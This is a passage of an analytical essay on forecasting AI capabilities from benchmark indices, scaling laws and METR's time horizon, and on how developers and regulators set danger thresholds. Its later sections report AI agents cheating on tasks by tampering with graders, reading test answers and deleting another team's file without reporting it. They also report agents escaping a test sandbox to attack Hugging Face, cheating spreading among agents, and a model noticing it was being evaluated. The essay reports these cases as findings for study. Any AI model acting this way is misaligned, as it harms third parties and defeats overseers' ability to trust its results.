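| WeirdML | 2.0 points | 7 points | 9 points |
| ARC-AGI | 5.3 points | 7 points | 17 points |

The column for existing models assumes that their index values are known exactly, which is never quite true. Even so, the same index forecast is much more useful for WeirdML than for ARC-AGI.

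Scores are even harder to forecast on a new benchmark where every model does badly, because the benchmark's difficulty and slope are also uncertain. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Suppose the best model has an ECI of 150 and scores 2%. If the benchmark is as steep as ARC-AGI, models should reach 50% at an ECI of about 169. If it is as shallow as WeirdML, they should reach 50% at about 199. GPT-5's ECI is 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, so even someone who forecasts the index accurately can't tell whether reaching 50% will take about one more advance of that size or two and a half.

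### One ability, or many that improve together?

There is good evidence that one dimension dominates. Zhu compared the factors in the benchmark scores with those that would appear by chance in random data of the same size, and only the first was larger than chance would produce. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reached a similar result with a different set of benchmarks. The first component captured about half of the variance, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. (This share isn't directly comparable with Ruan and colleagues' 80%, because the benchmarks and models differ and Epoch AI had to fill in many missing scores.)

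The borderline second component is small but easy to interpret. It combines good results on agent tasks with poor results on vision and advanced math, and the five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Claude. This hardly matters for comparing overall progress, but it could be the most important thing the index leaves out for someone who needs to predict how a particular model will do on an agent benchmark.

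The essay gives two possible explanations for the dominant dimension, "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, models have one underlying ability, and improving it helps with everything. In the contingent case, abilities are largely separate but rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The essay treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents hasn't made its models exceptional at advanced math. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* still lists the cause of the correlations as an open question.

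The answer affects how far a forecaster can trust the index. If the deep explanation is right, a rise in the index should carry over to abilities that no developer has specifically trained, whereas under the contingent one it should carry over only to abilities that developers keep working on. The essay suggests testing this with a benchmark of something unusual that is absent from models' training data, but developers don't disclose all of that data, so it is hard to know what would count as unusual.

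The choice of benchmarks also limits what an index can cover. The general ECI includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 of them to build a separate cyber index. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may get a low general ECI even if it is very capable in its own field.

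## When does the average trend itself mislead?

An average or index covers only the tests someone chose for it, and that choice affects how fast the average rises and whether progress seems to be speeding up or slowing down. Even a smooth, representative average can mislead if developers change how they train their models, because the old curve then no longer applies.

### The same models, different trends

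Suppose that three models, A, B and C, come out a year apart and get these invented scores:

| Task | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| Science questions | 70% | 84% | 92% |
| Bug fixing | 20% | 44% | 72% |
| Research plans | 4% | 8% | 10% |
| Competition math | 2% | 20% | 62% |

Here are three reasonable ways to average them:

| Average | A | B | C | Gain from A to B | Gain from B to C |
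|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first four tasks, equal weights | 46% | 58% | 68% | 12 | 10 |
| first four tasks, half the weight on bug fixing | 37% | 53% | 69% | 16 | 16 |
| competition math instead of word problems, equal weights | 24% | 39% | 59% | 15 | 20 |

Progress slows in the first row, stays constant in the second and speeds up in the third, even though the models are the same. All three curves are smooth, so we can't use smoothness to choose between them.

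The first average slows down partly because word problems are nearly saturated. Model C gets 98% of them right, so further gains on them can add at most half a point to the four-task average. If half the tasks in a suite are nearly saturated, the average can rise only half as fast as the scores on the other tasks. Meanwhile, abilities that the suite doesn't test can keep improving. Scores on competition math, which the first average excludes, rose 42 points between Models B and C.

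Ho and colleagues built their index because most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. An index can add harder benchmarks and keep the same scale, but a nearly saturated benchmark still measures capability imprecisely. On a benchmark whose scores rise as slowly with capability as WeirdML's, going from 50% to 51% corresponds to half a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while going from 97% to 98% corresponds to about 5 points. Either rise is a single question on a 100-question test. The index values of the newest models therefore depend mostly on the few benchmarks that those models haven't nearly solved.

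### Tasks that are easy to grade

Research planning counts for little in any of these averages, and real suites often leave such tasks out. A program can check a sum or run code in seconds, but judging a research plan takes an expert's time, and experts may disagree.

Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks on which success is easy to verify. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that this choice distorts the picture of AI progress. They see a "growing chasm" between performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones. In the first results from their own open-ended tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents.

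Training could widen such a gap. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reinforce the attempts that succeed, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and math. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The tasks easiest to put into a benchmark are therefore also among the easiest to train on, and an average over them probably overstates progress on other tasks.

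METR, the research organization behind the time horizon, tested this in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, one task was to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while it rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

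So there is good evidence of a gap, but weaker evidence that it is growing. The rejected papers come from a single round of tests, and METR's ratings suggest that models are improving at open-ended work too. We can't compare a rating of "borderline" with a percentage on a coding test, so these results don't show which kind of ability is improving faster.

Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of task that models should be able to complete, extrapolated from benchmarks, with the lengths OpenAI and Google report for work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

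If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a constant ratio of 33 would only mean a delay of about 20 months, and the trend would still have the right slope. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolation from June to October. Part of the ratio may come from Naam's method, because he converted an index value into a task length for the models instead of measuring it. Employees may also give newer models harder work, which would hide some progress. Still, this is direct evidence that a benchmark trend can overestimate both the level of practical ability and its growth.

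### When the same compute goes further

The scaling laws in the first section assume that a developer keeps using the same training recipe, but developers improve their recipes all the time. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the most capable available. Public estimates of their compute have usually been too high. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

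How quickly an old compute curve goes out of date depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, and estimates of this vary widely. Ho and colleagues find that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older estimate of three times and arrives at 16 to 60 times. Suppose an average score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Better algorithms would then raise it by this much each year, even if compute stayed the same:

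| Compute savings per year | Annual rise at constant compute |
|---|---|
| 3× | 4.8 points |
| 6× | 7.8 points |
| 16× | 12.0 points |
| 60× | 17.8 points |

The estimates measure different things. The threefold figure covers pretraining up to 2023. MIRI's range also includes later stages of training, and it tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, many of which were catching up with models that had used more. But even with the lowest estimate, a two-year-old curve would be almost 10 points too low in this example. The error would be shared across tasks, so averaging more of them wouldn't reduce it.

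Loss has a similar problem. Pretraining loss doesn't register what a model learns in reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. The Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists figures from Kaplan's note for several OpenAI models. The last column is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
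| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 index points higher because OpenAI trained it to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but it scores 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) also have almost the same loss, but their index values rise from 130 to 133 to 140.

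A two-step prediction fitted to models like GPT-4o would therefore have greatly underestimated o1, even with a perfect forecast of its loss. This doesn't undermine the back-tests in earlier sections, which predicted the scores of models before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan says loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he criticizes using it as a limit on AI development, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed in combination with other measures.

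### METR's time horizon

Forecasters can avoid estimating compute by extrapolating over time instead. The best-known such trend is METR's time horizon, usually given as the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR timed hired programmers on many of its tasks. In one example from Understanding AI, people took about eight hours to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies.

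METR then fits an S-curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the capability index, t is the human working time, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, that probability is 50%. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

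The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long a model can work on its own. Models are usually much faster than people at the tasks they solve (METR, 2026).

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. But the doubling time was already getting shorter. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every 210 days, and 6.5-fold if it doubles every 135.

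Progress on capability indices also sped up. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the top score on Epoch's index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more emphasis on reinforcement learning. The earlier trend was fairly straight, so forecasters could not have predicted the speedup from it alone.

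### A forecast overtaken in weeks

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, made a forecast that allowed for uncertainty about the pace of progress. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model measured by then, had a time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent progress might have been faster than that trend, Cotra raised the estimate to 24 hours, with a one in five chance of less than 15 hours and a one in five chance of more than 40.

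In February, METR estimated that the next model, Opus 4.6, already had a horizon of about 12 hours. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) concluded that the forecast was much too low and guessed that the year-end horizon would exceed 100 hours.

The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is weak evidence by itself, since its 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If Opus 4.5's horizon was 4.8 hours, the improvement could be anything from almost nothing to nearly four doublings. Opus 4.5's interval was also wide, from under two hours to over 20. Even if the horizon kept doubling only every seven months, ten more months would turn 5.3 hours into 14, 12 into 32 and 66 into 178. So uncertainty about the horizon in February produces a wider range than Cotra had allowed for the whole year.

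Cotra's stronger evidence came from METR's task suite, which had 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. With so few unsolved tasks left, the suite could hardly distinguish a very capable model from an even more capable one. Cotra doubted that METR could create suitable new tasks fast enough to measure the horizon at the end of the year.

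The next big advance, Claude Mythos Preview, confirmed the problem. Anthropic announced the model in April, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR put its time horizon at "at least" 16 hours and said this was near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. METR's November update added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, though the update's full title ends with the words "getting harder to measure".

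### How solid is the slope?

When a benchmark has few long tasks, its results depend heavily on which ones are chosen. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only six tasks between two and four hours long when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved none of them. Most of the six came from cybersecurity contests. A developer that trained its models on such contests could raise their time horizon considerably without making them better at software work in general.

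The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human working times, some of which are only estimates. If these times are all wrong in the same direction by a plausible amount, every horizon shifts by a factor of up to 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't affect how fast they grow. METR may have used stronger programmers for harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this.

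A steady doubling time also doesn't mean that models improve by equal amounts with each doubling. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how task difficulty for AI varies with task length. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily for shorter and longer tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models could move through the 2-to-30-minute range with little real improvement, and this would look like an acceleration on METR's chart.

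### Two models, two trends

Claude Mythos Preview also broke the trend in AECI. Anthropic includes internal benchmarks as well as public ones in this index, so its values aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fits a straight line to the scores of its best models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only 1 point above the line, within the margin of error.

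The old trend continued among Opus models, but tracking Anthropic's best model showed a jump. Estimates of the new slope depended just as much on where Anthropic placed the break. With the break at Opus 4.5, growth increased from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, it increased from 15.7 to 67.4. The higher figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, which came only two months after Opus 4.6.

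In a 2026 post, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd discusses several explanations for the jump. It could have been a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up with other companies. Anthropic might also have used an unusually large amount of compute, since Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models and may have been about five times as large. In these cases, the faster pace wouldn't last. It could last if models were acquiring general skills for long tasks, or if AI was making Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

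The faster pace lasted at least until the autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR assessed Anthropic's progress in October and found that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the new trend at about 29 points a year, almost the same as the lower of Anthropic's two estimates from April. The higher estimate, 67 points, relied on a single exceptional model and was far too high.

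The cause of the acceleration remains disputed, and it matters for extrapolating further. METR thinks that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. dprkay redrew METR's chart by model family and found that a one-time jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits well.

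In November 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offered another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The industry's acceleration in 2024 came mainly from OpenAI, which then took the lead. Anthropic's models didn't start improving faster until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company may have sped up only once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning. A trend line through the best model at each date would then combine two companies' separate histories, and the second acceleration in that line would not be a reason to expect a third.

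### Is a revised trend still the best forecast?

One could reply that a broken trend may still be more useful than anything else. Once it has changed, a forecaster can fit a new line, and the alternative is often intuition. Todd's record of forecasts allows a rough check. In Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, he scores predictions from the previous 18 months, including five formal ones of his own:

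| Quantity | Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very difficult math problems) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 6 hours | on track in October 2026 |

His other two formal forecasts were about the share of work tasks done with AI and the revenue of leading AI companies. By October, both were still within his range, although he thought he might have been too optimistic about revenue. Both clear misses were on single benchmarks, while the forecasts that held up were about broader quantities. That fits the pattern in the back-tests, but five forecasts by one person are very few, and some can't be scored until the end of the year.

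The benchmark misses may also overstate the error in forecasting general capability. If FrontierMath scores rise as steeply with general capability as ARC-AGI scores do, the gap between 32% and 94% corresponds to about 17 points on Epoch AI's index, less than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A forecaster who underestimated general progress by about one generation of models could therefore have missed the benchmark score by 62 percentage points.

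Todd's explanation of his misses supports using revised trends. In early 2025, he wasn't sure whether the faster pace since 2024 would continue or return to the earlier average, so he often chose a figure halfway between them. The faster pace continued, and he would have done better by extending it. Most other forecasters were further off. On the 80% time horizon, most expected three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached that in April.

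But this record comes from a period in which every break was an acceleration. Suppose an index rises by 8 points one year, 15 the next and 29 the year after. At the second break, someone who extends the latest slope predicts a gain of 15 points, which is 14 too low, and someone who averages the two known slopes predicts 11.5, which is 17.5 too low. If growth instead falls back to 8 points, the averaged forecast is only 3.5 points too high, while the forecast from the latest slope is 7 too high. Forecasts from recent trends did well in Todd's scores while progress was accelerating, but we can't tell from those scores how such forecasts would do in a slowdown.

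A better general trend would also not have been enough to predict the progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and finding new ideas.

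## Which capability claims need a forecast for the task itself?

Whether a forecaster needs more than the general trend depends on the question. An average works for claims about many tasks at once, but it can't by itself support five other kinds of claim:

| Claim | Example | What decides whether it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A named ability will reach a set level | the next model will fix 75% of the bugs in a test | the score on that test |
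| A model will lack an ability | the next model won't be able to break into well-protected networks | the level of that ability, whatever the others are |
| A chain of steps will succeed | a model will plan, run and write up an experiment | mostly the weakest steps |
| None of many hazards will appear | a model will have none of 50 dangerous abilities | the most advanced of the 50 |
| A model will behave in a certain way | an agent won't cheat on its tasks | what the model does, as opposed to what it can do |

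### Improvement, investment and rankings

Suppose a forecaster predicts that the next model will average 60% over a suite, with a standard error of 3 points. Single-task scores vary around the average with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the forecaster doesn't know which tasks will score high or low. If the current model averages 50%, the next one will almost certainly have a higher average, because the forecast would otherwise have to be too high by more than three standard errors.

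Broad rankings are nearly as safe. If the forecast for a rival model is 70 ± 3, the rival will have the higher average 99% of the time. On any one task, it will have the higher score only 68% of the time if the two models' deviations are independent. (Tasks that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other too, so the real figure is probably somewhat higher.)

A company deciding whether to pay for a larger model can also rely on an average score if its customers use models for hundreds of kinds of work. Some uses will improve less than expected and others more, but revenue depends on all of them together. The average is reliable here only if the benchmark suite weights tasks roughly as the customers do.

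### A named ability, present or absent

The same forecast is much less useful for the claim that the model will score at least 75% on one named task. The error now has two parts, and if they are independent its standard deviation is

√(3² + 15²) = 15.3 points

A score of 75% is 0.98 standard deviations above the forecast, so the chance of reaching it is about 16%. For the average, 75% is five standard errors away. The table shows how the two chances change if the forecast average is lower:

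| Forecast average | Chance that the average reaches 75% | Chance that a given task reaches 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 in 3.5 million | 16% |
| 50% | practically 0 | 5% |
| 40% | practically 0 | 1% |

The claim that the model will stay below 75% on the task also has a 16% chance of being wrong. Someone planning a product might accept that risk. But if the task is breaking into well-protected networks, the risk is very high, and near certainty about the average score does not reduce it.

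A forecast for the task itself can help a lot. On well-behaved tasks, the better methods might reduce the standard deviation of the error to about 5 points, which would cut the probability of reaching 75% from 16% to about 0.1%. But those methods only work when small models already score above chance, and claims that a model lacks an ability are usually about abilities that small models don't show.

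The table also understates how often large misses occur, because it assumes a normal distribution. A forecaster would have missed GPT-3's addition score by 80 points, which is more than five standard deviations under that assumption and so should almost never happen. Abrupt jumps of the kind Ganguli and colleagues warned about make large misses much more common than that.

### Chains of steps

Many useful or dangerous projects succeed only if every step does. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the project is the product of their success rates. The average success rate is 80% in every row of this table:

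| Success rates of the five steps | Chance that all five succeed |
|---|---|
| 80%, 80%, 80%, 80%, 80% | 33% |
| 100%, 100%, 100%, 60%, 40% | 24% |
| 95%, 95%, 95%, 95%, 20% | 16% |
| 100%, 100%, 100%, 100%, 0% | 0% |

If a task has five independent steps with an average success rate of 80%, the chance of completing all five is at most 33%. If the same runs tend to fail at every step, the chance can be as high as 80%, because a run that gets through one step is then likely to get through the others.

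Second attempts matter even more. If an agent notices each failure and tries once more with the same chance of success, a step that works 80% of the time works 96% of the time. A chain of five such steps then succeeds 82% of the time instead of 33%. A forecaster therefore has to know how well the model detects its own mistakes, which is another single ability that an average score doesn't measure.

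### Many hazards

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of acquiring each of 50 dangerous abilities. If these chances are independent, the probability that it acquires at least one is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

If all 50 are held back by the same missing skill, they would appear together or not at all, so the probability that at least one appears could be as low as 2%. An average risk of 2% is therefore compatible with very different overall risks.

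If the hazards are independent, each would need a probability of about 0.1% to bring the overall risk below 5%. To support that figure with 95% confidence, a method would have to correctly forecast absence in all of about 3,000 independent cases. Ye and colleagues' collection of BIG-bench results, one of the largest, covers only 313 tasks.

### How a model behaves

An average of capability scores doesn't measure how often a model cheats. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, measures this separately in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. An agent cheats if, for example, it tampers with the program that scores its work or crosses a boundary to reach its goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another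 team was still using and didn't report it.

Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
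| four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and almost 8 times the lowest among Google's models alone. Small differences mean little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Opus 5.5 cheated less than Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, so cheating may be falling as models improve. It could equally have fallen because developers started training against it, in which case a capability trend wouldn't predict the next model's rate.

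A low rate of cheating doesn't guarantee good results on other behavior. 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tracker, gives figures for prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon resisted these attacks best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Yet Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, much more often than the leading models.

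Even an average cheating rate of 0.8% could come from a problem concentrated in one scenario. A model that cheats 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24 has this average. And if an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs, and the runs are independent, it has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs.

Behavior also depends on the setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated when the record of their teammates' work was empty, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. A cheating rate measured on agents working alone could therefore be much too low for the same agents in a team.

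UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an automated monitor to look for cheating. It treats the results as lower bounds on how much cheating occurs, because the monitor may miss some cases.

### Thresholds in safety frameworks

Several leading developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have published frontier safety frameworks that specify which abilities would be too dangerous without stronger safeguards. A developer that releases a model without those safeguards is in effect claiming that the model lacks the ability.

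In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes the thresholds that Anthropic applied to that model in February 2026. A model reaches AI R&D-4 if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic", and AI R&D-5 if it can "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity as the ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was already rewriting its framework that August, so the wording may change.

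These are claims about named abilities, and the cybersecurity threshold also requires a chain of steps. A general index can show that a model deserves attention, but it can't show whether the model has crossed such a threshold. OpenAI's system card for its newest models includes a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the contents list in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the card also assesses biological, cyber and self-improvement threats separately.

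Anthropic's automated tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, because the model had saturated most of them. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. At first, two thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and three thought it probably could after three months of work on its tools and setup. After Anthropic contacted these five, none of the 16 held either view, because the five had either meant a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

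Mowshowitz objects that the survey asked whether replacement was more likely than not, while claiming that the capability is absent requires ruling replacement out. If all 16 employees had put the probability at 40%, the result would still have been 0 of 16.

Answering the survey question does require a short-term forecast of what three more months of work could add to a finished model. Anthropic also expected "with high probability" that near-future models could cross the threshold. But that prediction includes no date or level of compute, so a developer couldn't use it to decide how large the next training run should be.

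On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the upcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold. After more tests, OpenAI concluded on September 1 that it did, making Astra the first model the company placed at this level. This early evidence gave OpenAI some time to strengthen its safeguards, but the company based the classification on tests of the model.

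Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from an industry association, describes three ways to make such decisions:

- A relative assessment compares the model with an earlier one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model does consistently worse on relevant benchmarks, the developer infers that it is safe too.
- A bottleneck assessment looks for a step in a dangerous project that novices can't complete and the model can't help with.
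- A threat simulation has people attempt a large part of the project, with and without the model.

A relative assessment comes closest to using an average. Suppose the developer knows the earlier model's score on a dangerous task and predicts the new model's score from other benchmarks, with a typical error of 7.1 points, as in Zhu's test. If the prediction is 20 points below the earlier score, the chance that the new model does better than the earlier one is about 0.2%. If it is 5 points below, the chance is 24%. The method is therefore reasonable when the new model is clearly weaker, but not when the two models are close. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that two models can do about equally well on general tests even though one has improved in a narrow, dangerous field.

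A bottleneck assessment relies on the fact that a project can't succeed if one of its essential steps has no chance of success. It fails if the experts overlook another route, or if someone can complete the step the model can't do without the model's help. A threat simulation doesn't need to assume that a particular step is essential, but it takes more time and people.

### Triggers based on compute or loss

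Governments can use training compute instead. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue against this classification, and the European Commission can also apply it to models trained with less compute.

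This trigger involves a forecast only of compute. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, a model with 100 billion parameters crosses 10^25 operations after about 17 trillion training tokens. The developer chooses the parameter count and the number of tokens, so, unlike with any capability threshold, it can know before training starts whether the model will cross.

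The rule uses compute only to decide which models need closer examination, so it avoids difficult claims about single abilities. Its weakness is that the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of six each year. At that rate, a model that took 10^25 operations to train in mid-2024 would take about 3 × 10^23 two years later. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, has the same weakness, although its threshold is higher, at 10^26 operations.

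Loss already reflects some of this algorithmic progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers use pretraining loss as a common measure. They would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the forecast behind OpenAI's proposal. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when loss on OpenAI's test text falls to about 0.68 to 0.70. He adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and says that developers may not be testing for them. He forecasts general progress but not performance on any particular task. His forecast may be a good reason to slow down and look, but developers can't use it to decide which tests or safeguards to prepare.

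The limit would also be hard to enforce. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. According to oaoage, Kaplan replied that a limit could also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a limit on loss would be better than no limit, but prefer other ways of slowing development. They warn that developers could get around the limit, for instance by building a very capable model that can't use the letter Z, which would have a higher loss on ordinary text but be almost as useful.

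| Rule | Trigger | Evidence | Forecast involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AI R&D-4 | ability to replace an entry-level researcher | tests and a staff survey | what three months of work on tools could add |
| OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold | ability to find and exploit unknown flaws unaided | tests of the model | an early warning from preliminary evidence |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 training operations | a count of operations | compute of a planned run |
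| Pachocki's proposal | a set level of loss, with other measures | measured loss | new abilities at about that level, but not which ones |

### Why not just test the finished model?

A developer that can test a model for an ability doesn't have to forecast that ability from smaller models. Testing also works for behavior, which scaling laws don't cover. A good test is better than any extrapolation for deciding whether to release a finished model.

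Test scores can be too high or too low. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) checked 1,518 records of 22 models attempting cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions or read the answers from the test's files. Strict instructions reduced the share of attempts with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under some of the instructions.

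The opposite error is to underestimate a model, which could have happened with Opus 4.6. In one test, it had to speed up a piece of low-level code, and Anthropic treated a 300-fold speedup as equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. The model achieved a 427-fold speedup with a new set of tools around it, more than twice its result with the standard setup. A developer that tested only the standard setup would have put the model below the 300-fold threshold.

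Even repeated failure doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. If a model fails all 100 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who can make thousands of attempts would probably succeed many times.

Testers may also have too little time. UK AISI had three working days with an early version of Opus 4.6, according to Mowshowitz. Another outside group, Apollo Research, gave no formal assessment because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested, and there wasn't enough time to work out what this meant for the results.

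Testing comes too late for some decisions. Before it has a model to test, a developer must decide whether to buy the chips, how to secure the computers and which safeguards to build. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its compute costs, according to Constantin, so the company needs to plan for it. Tests can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

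### Testing during scaling

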